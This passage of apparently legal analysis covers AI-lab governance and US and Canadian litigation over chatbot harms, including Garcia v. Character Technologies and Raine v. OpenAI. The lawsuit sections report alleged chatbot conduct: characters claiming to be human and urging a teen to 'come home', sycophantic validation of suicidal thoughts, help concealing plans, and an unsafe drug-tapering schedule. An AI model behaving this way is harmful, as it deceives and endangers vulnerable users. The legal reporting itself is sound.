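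Several labs have organized as public benefit corporations, which are profit-making companies whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Latsonas points out that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what this balance requires. The clothing company Patagonia is also a public benefit corporation. Greg Curtis, who runs its nonprofit shareholder, told Latsonas that the form can slide into "greenwashing" because managers can always cite one of several aims.

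The public cannot enforce this balance either. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. Shareholders can sue over the balance, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's recent valuation of $500 billion, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), that stake would be worth $10 billion. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so a listing would let far more investors sue.

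Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the design it announced in 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in the company would elect a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. The trust serves a purpose that matches the company's own and has no individual beneficiaries. Anthropic explained that the company could enforce the trust, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough shares for long enough. Large supermajorities of shareholders could also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees have real influence over who runs the company, but members of the public have no right to complain about how they use it.

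### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged this in court, and they used that leverage to obtain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) comes closest to an enforceable version of the Charter's clause. In it, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The agreement also requires the new corporation to publish the Charter.

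The most important condition is that the corporation's directors must consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security, instead of balancing it against the shareholders' financial interests as usual. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not sit on its board. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or of mission. Senior staff must also be available to meet his office every quarter.

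Only OpenAI and the California attorney general can enforce their agreement, in San Francisco Superior Court. If OpenAI's directors traded safety for revenue, the attorney general could ask a judge to make the company comply, but the agreement provides no compensation for people hurt by a model. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to give them up.

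Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The conditions also require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the corporation's board, so the two boards may overlap almost entirely. The campaign group Not For Private Gain lists the nonprofit's right to govern AGI itself among the safeguards the restructuring removed. Still, the mission-only rule is more specific than anything in the Charter, and a public official with a budget for outside experts can check compliance, though he would have to be willing to act against a company he has already cleared.

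### Musk's attempt to enforce the founding mission

In August 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, mainly for breach of charitable trust, a claim the public cannot bring. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He alleged that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source, and that the founders had broken both promises. He also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

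A gift for a specific purpose can create a charitable trust, but a gift for an organisation's general purposes does not. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial because she considered it "a toss-up" whether a trust existed. The law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting.

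The judge's January 2026 ruling was more favorable to donors. Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had no right to sue. She traced the rule back to a 1964 decision in which California's Supreme Court ended the attorney general's monopoly on enforcing charitable trusts and let people with a "special interest" sue as well. In a 2005 case, a foundation that had endowed a chair in heart surgery research at UCLA was allowed to sue over the university's failure to fill it properly. She held that Musk, as a donor, had the same kind of interest. But the 1964 court did not extend the right to sue to the general public, because it wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation."

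The judge also found enough evidence for a trial. It included a private note from November 2017 in which Brockman wrote that if the founders became a for-profit benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". The ruling decided only that the facts were in dispute. Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial opened in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

The nine jurors never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, because they first had to decide whether Musk had sued within the three-year limit. They took less than two hours to find that he had not, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI had argued that the three-year period had begun by 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm. Musk dated the breach, or at least his discovery of it, to Microsoft's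 $10 billion investment in 2023. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would struggle because the timing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury. *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), published on 26 November by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, still gave the May verdict as the outcome and mentioned no ruling on appeal.

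No court has decided whether OpenAI's founding mission binds it. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that private enforcement is difficult in practice, because a company can drift from its mission over several years and a donor who waits until the change is unmistakable may sue too late. Musk also did not sue over safety. He wanted $150 billion sent to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone, and a complete victory would have paid nothing to anyone ChatGPT had harmed.

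### One user and eight billion beneficiaries

Letting the public sue would not resolve conflicts of interest among its members. For example, a lab might have to decide whether to release the weights of a model that is excellent at designing medicines and somewhat useful for designing poisons. Patients in countries that cannot afford the commercial version would gain from the release, while the likely targets of a poisoning would be safer without it. Whatever the directors chose, they would favour some people over others, and those who lost out could call the choice disloyal.

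Pension fund trustees face a milder version of this conflict, between retired and working members. Their members are known and written rules govern how they divide a fixed sum of money, so a court can check whether they were fair. No such rules exist for a duty owed to humanity. A judge could still recognise an extreme case, such as directors who hid a danger to protect their own shares, and the attorneys general's mission-only rule would cover that. Most hard decisions about releasing a model are less clear-cut.

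The woman who confides in her chatbot is in a better position, because a court can identify her, ask what she entrusted to the company and see whether the company used it against her, and she can bring the claim herself. A duty of loyalty to her is workable and would fill a gap in negligence law, though legislators would probably have to create it. Loyalty is the wrong thing to demand for the heart patient whose hospital used an AI agent, because he only needed the developer to take reasonable care not to kill him, rather than to put his interests first.

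## Claims that a chatbot harmed its own user

People who say a chatbot injured them, and the families of users who died, have mostly sued for negligence and products liability rather than disloyalty. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first such suits and produced a detailed early ruling on what a chatbot company owes its users. Megan Garcia filed it in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She blamed Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and professionals such as therapists.

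### What Garcia alleged

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, her May 2025 order on the defendants' motions to dismiss. She had to assume the allegations were true, and no one has since proved them at trial.

According to Garcia, her son downloaded the app in April 2023 and was addicted to it within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of their messages were romantic or sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who knew nothing about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and suspected social media was to blame. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found the phone five days later and asked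 that character what it would say if he came home to it right away. It urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her claims included strict products liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She said the design of Character Technologies' app had made such a death foreseeable. The characters typed hesitations like "Uhm", displayed the dots that appear when a person is writing, and often insisted they were human. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children of 12.

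### Why the app was a product and its ideas were not

Florida applies strict products liability only to a "product", but the rule its Supreme Court adopted does not define the word. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas or words as products. For example, one mother said that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. She lost because her complaint was about what the game expressed. But courts sometimes treat the thing that delivers the words as a product. In a 2022 Florida case, a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit someone, who blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The trial judge treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design and not the information on the screen.

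Conway divided Garcia's complaint in the same way, treating the sexual messages and the remarks about suicide as content. Garcia's complaints about design were that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters seem human. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

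This reasoning lets a family bring a design claim even when the immediate danger was something the chatbot wrote. But design will be hard to separate from expression. An age check is plainly part of the app, but a character that stutters, flirts and says it is human does so in words, and judges might classify that feature differently. Conway also had few precedents. The Lyft ruling came from a trial court, and another Florida opinion she cited was a recommendation that no judge had adopted before the parties ended the case.

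### Why Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care

The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Setzer and so owed him no duty. Florida courts ordinarily impose a duty to prevent someone's suicide only on a defendant who has taken custody of that person, such as a hospital that confines a patient. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son but argued that its control over the app was enough. Conway noted that she had cited no authority for that argument.

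The negligence claim survived on the more general ground that the defendants had created a danger. In Florida, anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" must reduce the risk or take precautions if they can control it. Conway found that Garcia had made many allegations that the defendants knew of the risks. Garcia alleged, for instance, that Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. Conway wrote that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

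That description probably fits a product that allegedly drew a child into a romance and then encouraged him to "come home", but it fits less well where a chatbot merely failed to help.

Conway also allowed the claim for failure to warn, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. The defendants wanted Garcia to show that she habitually monitored his technology or read warnings, but Conway knew of no authority that required this. Conway also allowed a claim based on a Florida statute against simulating sexual acts online for a child under 16, partly because neither side had argued it in detail. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

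She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for this claim, and Setzer's conversations were all on a screen. Even if the companies' conduct had been outrageous enough, it was directed at Setzer, and his mother was not present to witness it. A parent who discovers the messages only after a child's death would face the same obstacle.

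### How Google stayed in the case

Google asked Conway to dismiss the claims against it because it had not made or distributed Character.AI. She refused, for two reasons.

One was that Garcia had plausibly described Google as a component manufacturer. A company that supplies a part can be liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the company played a substantial role in integrating the part into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the model underlying the app was invented and first built at Google, where Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on an earlier language model, LaMDA. Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. She also alleged that Google later supplied computing services without which the app could not have existed. Conway said that using technology similar to what Google had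 already made public would not make Google a component supplier, but Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and took part in the integration.

The other reason was that Google might have aided and abetted the wrong. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help. Google's internal research on the dangers of its models could support an inference that it knew, and it had helped by tailoring its services to Character Technologies' needs. Conway contrasted this with a 2023 Supreme Court case about Twitter, whose services had been open to everyone on the same terms.

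Google disagreed strongly with the ruling. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that the two companies were "entirely separate". Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, called the component ruling "historic" but acknowledged that the court "did not pick winners or losers". Frontier developers have reason to study the ruling, since many chatbots run on a model another company trained. A lab that helped a companion app adapt its model would look much like Google as Garcia described it, while one that sold identical access to every customer would have a better defence.

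Garcia settled with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, or whether the companies were careless or caused her son's death. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and her order does not bind other judges, even in her own district. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". The settlement isn't evidence for or against his view, because companies settle for many reasons.

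### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August in San Francisco. Edelson PC, the family's law firm, later filed the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, which alleges that he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it about his anxiety. It alleges that ChatGPT later discussed methods of suicide with him, urged him to hide a sign of his plans that he wanted his family to find, and offered to draft a farewell note.

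The parents attribute this to the design of GPT-4o, the model their son used, and especially to three features. One is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They allege that the model validated even his most self-destructive thoughts. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of him he let people see, while ChatGPT had "seen it all".

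The parents say the chatbot's persistent memory, which stored personal details from earlier conversations, also deepened their son's dependence. Garcia (2025) warned a Senate committee about chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

The parents' most specific allegation is that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's refusals. In 2022, they say, ChatGPT refused outright to answer questions about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with instructions to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI also told ChatGPT not to encourage self-harm, but the parents consider that incompatible with never leaving the conversation. In February 2025, they allege, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in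 risky situations". Their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

A jury might find these allegations more persuasive than a general complaint that ChatGPT was too friendly. The parents identify a safeguard, the date OpenAI removed it and a commercial motive, since they say refusals interrupted use. They also provide an alternative design for comparison. OpenAI can respond that cutting off a distressed teenager is also dangerous and that many clinicians would rather keep him talking. That is a serious argument, and under Hand's formula a court would have to weigh the burden the old refusals placed on other users.

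OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported its central claim that Raine's full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI said Raine told ChatGPT that he had shown risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before using it. OpenAI also said ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reported that he also told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help.

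OpenAI also blamed the way he had used the product. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company's lawyers argue that he broke the terms of use, disguised his intentions and deliberately got around the safety filters. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

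The referrals are OpenAI's best evidence that it had a working safeguard. They may also help the parents, who can argue that a system that detected an emergency 100 times should have done more than repeat the referral. Whether that argument is fair depends on what else ChatGPT wrote in the same conversations, which the full transcripts would show.

The terms of use are a weaker defence. In California a minor can usually disaffirm a contract, as Garcia sought to do with any agreement her son had made with Character Technologies. Misuse is no defence to a products liability claim if the company could have foreseen it, and a rule against evading filters is evidence that the company expects users to try. California juries can divide responsibility even in strict liability cases, so the user's conduct could still reduce the damages.

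An answer disputes the facts and raises defences, so it does not produce a ruling on whether the parents have a valid legal claim.

### Proving what caused a suicide

A family must first show that the company's conduct contributed to the death. Under California's standard jury instruction, the conduct must be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It need not be the only cause, but it does not count if the same harm would have happened without it.

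A defendant is responsible for the harm it does to an unusually vulnerable person, and for making an existing illness worse, so a user's earlier suicidal thoughts do not rule out a claim. But the company can use evidence of those thoughts to argue that the user would have died anyway.

The jury must compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had taken proper care, not if the chatbot had never existed. If the breach in *Raine* was the change to the instructions in February 2025, jurors would have to decide whether refusals under the earlier instructions would have led Adam to stop, tell someone or look for the same help elsewhere. The chats are unusually good evidence because they record what he asked, how the model responded and what he did next, often to the minute. But they can't settle everything. His rising use after February might mean that the new instructions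 drew him in, or that he was already getting worse and turned to ChatGPT more often. Psychiatrists will probably testify for both sides.

The company may also argue that the suicide was an independent act that breaks the legal connection between its conduct and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is generally not liable if the victim understood the act and could control it, but may be liable if the carelessness caused an uncontrollable impulse. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable in either case if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

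If courts applied that rule strictly, it would defeat many negligence claims over chatbots, because the logs may show someone planning calmly for weeks. The families' best reply is that the design was careless because of the risk of suicide. If a company should have added a safeguard because some users are suicidal, a user's suicide is hardly an independent event. Groban's treatment of other people's conduct in *Gilead* supports this argument.

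Another California precedent helps the companies, but only against claims that a chatbot failed to help. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that it has even less responsibility because it never agreed to counsel anyone. But the Raines say that ChatGPT encouraged their son and gave him information that helped him die, and *Nally* does not protect a person who does that.

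### California's coordinated cases

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November 2025, four over deaths and three by living users. One came from the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. The plaintiffs asked the courts to coordinate the seven suits with *Raine*. OpenAI supported the request, but Raine's parents opposed it.

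Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order dated 3 February. By then the proceeding, JCCP 5431, covered 12 cases, including one about a user who killed someone else. Coordination puts one judge in charge of the work before trial, but each case remains a separate lawsuit and can have its own trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that the first eight cases alone would require testimony from at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

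Most of the suits allege strict products liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as unfair business practices. Families of people who died also allege wrongful death. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions as well as suicidal thoughts. Allan Brooks, for example, is suing over a delusional disorder that he says ChatGPT caused. His claim may be harder to win than a claim over a death, because the harm he alleges is purely mental.

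Four of the November suits also cite the California statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. A violation would help the families prove breach, though they would still have to prove causation. The word "deliberately" is an obstacle because a model's reply does not show what anyone at OpenAI intended. The families would probably need evidence that staff knew such replies were likely and chose to allow them.

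Later complaints have added little to the basic theories. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which a mother filed that June, lists the same seven claims as *Raine*. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim for negligent undertaking.

The litigation has moved slowly. Murphy's order paused the cases, including any proceedings on demurrers, until a judge was appointed to manage them. The state's Judicial Council then centralised the cases in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. At a hearing on 24 July 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the judge was only beginning to plan litigation that could last for years. In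 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

As of early December 2026, no ruling on a demurrer had been reported in the coordinated California cases, so the court had yet to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI owed these users a duty of care.

### When the advice was medical

Two newer suits in California's state courts are closer to the opening painkiller example. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. They say ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with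 spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs.

Causation in these two cases is more like causation in an ordinary medical case, because neither involves a suicide. The parents must show that their daughter followed the schedule because ChatGPT supplied it, and that she would have lived if she had kept taking her old dose. The pastor must show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner and that earlier treatment would have helped. Medical records and chat logs can provide much of the evidence. OpenAI may reply that a reasonable person would have consulted a doctor before changing a prescription.

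Products liability is harder to apply here than in *Garcia*, because the alleged danger lies almost entirely in the information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the book's ideas were not a product and that its publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other judges had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It also suggested that faulty software might be similar to the charts. A personalised dosing schedule looks more like a chart than a book. OpenAI also differs from the publisher in *Winter*, which only printed an author's work, because OpenAI's own system composed the advice.

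If a court agreed that a licensing law applied to ChatGPT, the plaintiffs could also argue that practising without a licence was evidence of negligence. However, licensing laws were written for human practitioners, and general information about a drug is not medical practice. The argument is strongest where a chatbot drew up a treatment plan for one patient, as the parents allege ChatGPT did.

### Moffatt and the airline's chatbot

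A plaintiff can also base a claim on the false statement itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on.

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not grant the reduction after travel, a rule given on another page of its website. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference and argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot.

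The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of a company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Rivers awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not need any to decide the case.

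The Air Canada decision is well known, but it is of limited use against frontier developers. It doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, and it concerned a chatbot that Air Canada used to answer questions about its own policies. The airline knew the correct answer, and a customer could reasonably expect it to. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that relying on any one answer is less reasonable, particularly if the screen displays a warning about mistakes.

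American law recognises liability for physical harm when someone negligently gives false information and another person reasonably acts on it. This rule fits the lawsuits over chatbots' medical advice quite well. California's Supreme Court applied it in 1997 to school officials who had written glowing references for a man accused of sexual misconduct, after he allegedly assaulted a pupil at his next school. A plaintiff using this rule against a chatbot company would have to show that the company was careless about a false answer that a reasonable user would trust, but not that the chatbot is a product.

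| Claim | Ruling | What the ruling decided | What it did not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*: products liability | Conway let it proceed | The app is a product for claims about its design | Whether the design was defective or caused the death |
| *Garcia*: negligence | Conway let it proceed | Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care | Whether the defendants were careless |
| *Garcia*: claims against Google | Conway let most proceed | A supplier of a model and computing services may be liable | What Google had actually contributed or known |
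| *Garcia*: intentional infliction of emotional distress | Conway dismissed it | The alleged conduct did not meet Florida's test | Whether Setzer's death was the defendants' fault |
| *Raine* and the other coordinated ChatGPT cases | No reported ruling on a demurrer by early December 2026 | One judge manages the cases before trial | Duty, product status, defect and causation |
| *Moffatt*: negligent misrepresentation | Rivers found for the customer | The airline was careless about its chatbot's accuracy | Whether a chatbot's developer would be liable |

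## The free-speech and platform-immunity defences

A chatbot company can also argue that US federal law bars a claim, however careless the company was. The First Amendment's protection of speech limits private lawsuits as well as censorship, because a court that awards damages for someone's words is using government power against speech. Section 230, a federal statute, shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. Either defence can end a case before a jury hears it.

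### Songs, films and a radio contest

American courts have rejected many claims that a song, film or game led someone to hurt themselves or others. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the plaintiffs blamed a song's lyrics for a suicide. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred their suit, because they could not show that the music was "directed and intended" to bring about listeners' imminent suicide and was likely to do so. Another California court ruled for a television network after a viewer copied a sexual assault from one of its films. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that restricted sales of violent video games to children.

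In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court reviewed these precedents and a contrary one, *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). In *Weirum*, a radio station ran a contest that sent listeners racing along city streets for cash, and someone died in a crash. California's Supreme Court held the station liable, saying that the First Amendment does not excuse a physical injury merely because the defendant caused it with words.

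A chatbot falls between the record and the radio contest. CBS released the same music to everyone, whereas a chatbot writes to one person about that person's situation and can keep replying after he says he is about to act. In this it is more like the radio station, which urged its listeners on as they drove. But a family that had to meet the test in *McCollum* would probably lose, because nobody at the company intends any particular reply.

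### The open question in *Garcia*

Character Technologies raised a free-speech defence when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit over her son's suicide, relying heavily on its users' right to receive speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that the company made this argument partly in response to the remedy Garcia wanted, a court order that would fundamentally change how the chatbots worked.

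Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the defendants had compared the characters to computer-controlled ones in video games. Courthouse News quoted her reply that what mattered was how the chatbot resembled protected media, not whether it did, and that the defendants had not explained how. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had speculated about AI and the First Amendment.

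Conway left open whether the outputs are protected speech, and the case settled before she could return to the question. Some readers have overstated her ruling. For example, a summary by the Tech Justice Law Project states that the outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack human intention.

The free-speech group FIRE thinks Conway should have answered the question in the company's favour. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* argues that people can express themselves with AI as they can with any other tool, so the First Amendment must protect the output. The group urged Conway to allow an immediate appeal, since her ruling might otherwise stand for years without review.

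Goldman calls Conway's doubt "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", because speech consists of stringing words together. In his view, she could reasonably have asked who was speaking. The companies had avoided that question by emphasising listeners, perhaps because a company that admits to publishing a chatbot's words is easier to sue for defamation. Goldman thinks they gave up some of their strongest arguments by doing so, and he is uneasy about celebrating a listener's rights when the listener was allegedly addicted to what he heard. He prefers an Illinois ruling, *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which the judge rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users. The judge reasoned that "addictive" seemed to be another way of calling the game engaging, and that speech is still protected when it is effective.

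Goldman is probably right that a chatbot's sentences are speech in the ordinary sense, but that would not settle a case like Garcia's. People are often liable for what they say, as in fraud, negligent misrepresentation and much medical malpractice. Garcia could also reply that many of her complaints, such as the lack of age checks, were about the app's design and would apply whatever the characters said.

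Other judges will have to decide the point. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a dispute over the same defence in a federal case about a shooting at Florida State University.

### Who supplied the information

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly to overrule a New York decision that treated an internet company as a publisher because it deleted some offensive posts and left others up. Under that decision, a company was safer if it deleted nothing. Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider", meaning information that someone else created or developed, even in part. If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's developer therefore depends mainly on whether someone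 else supplied the information at issue.

A service remains responsible for its own words and for some failures unrelated to publishing. In 2016, for example, the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a website for failing to warn her that rapists were using it to find victims. The website had allegedly learned about them from another source.

The simplest argument against giving chatbots Section 230 protection is that nobody else wrote their output. The magazine *Reason* takes this view, as does Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI can generate poetry and polemics. He suggested that such content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so falls outside the statute, as quoted in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*.

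Gorsuch was echoing the statute, which expressly covers software that picks, chooses, analyses, digests, reorganises or translates content. A developer can argue that a model does this, since it learned from other people's text and answers a user's prompt. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* responds with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words and patterns they have encountered before, and are still liable if the result is defamatory.

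That response is convincing when the model's statement appears nowhere else, but less so when the model closely follows a source. If the chatbot in the painkiller case had copied the fatal dose from a forum post and linked to it, the developer would have a reasonable Section 230 defence against the daughter's claim, but the defence would be weak if the model had made up the number.

The closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Investors said they were deceived by Facebook ads that were part of a scheme to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks, and alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false statements. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in March 2026, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. Seeborg accepted that the tool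 needed the scammers' prompts but said that the language it produced "is still the creation of Meta". He also allowed the negligence claim without requiring a special relationship, because the investors alleged that Meta had done more than fail to act.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. Section 230 protected Meta in that case because the scammers alone had created the content. In June, Seeborg ruled against the *Bouck* plaintiffs too, holding that federal securities law barred their state-law claims because those claims now depended on false statements by Meta.

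*Bouck* is a good answer to the argument that the user's prompt makes the output the user's own. But it is a trial judge's ruling on allegations, and a conversation with a chatbot may be more interactive than an ad. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites a 2024 ruling, from the same federal district, that a website keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. That ruling is compatible with *Bouck* because users had still written the posts.

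Lawyers disagree about how readily courts will apply Section 230 to generative AI. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes judges as increasingly reluctant to do so, at least on a motion to dismiss. The data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts would extend the statute as far as they could. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no Section 230 immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

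A developer's free-speech defence is strongest if the AI's output is the developer's own speech, but Section 230 protects the developer only if the output is someone else's. Courts let defendants argue both in the alternative, though a plaintiff's lawyers can quote each argument against the other.

### The social media addiction cases

Social media companies have already raised both defences in litigation that has reached a jury verdict. Thousands of young users, parents and school districts have sued Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, alleging that their platforms addicted children. Judge Kuhl manages the cases in California's state courts, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers manages the federal ones.

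In the 2023 ruling that let negligence claims proceed, Kuhl gave several reasons for not treating the platforms as products. They were intangible, and their necessary functions were too hard to define for a court to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. They also adapted to each user, as a service would. A chatbot adapts even more closely to its user. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI has described ChatGPT in the coordinated cases as a "software based service". If the judge in those cases agrees, the families could lose their strict products liability claims, but Kuhl's reasoning would still support a negligence claim.

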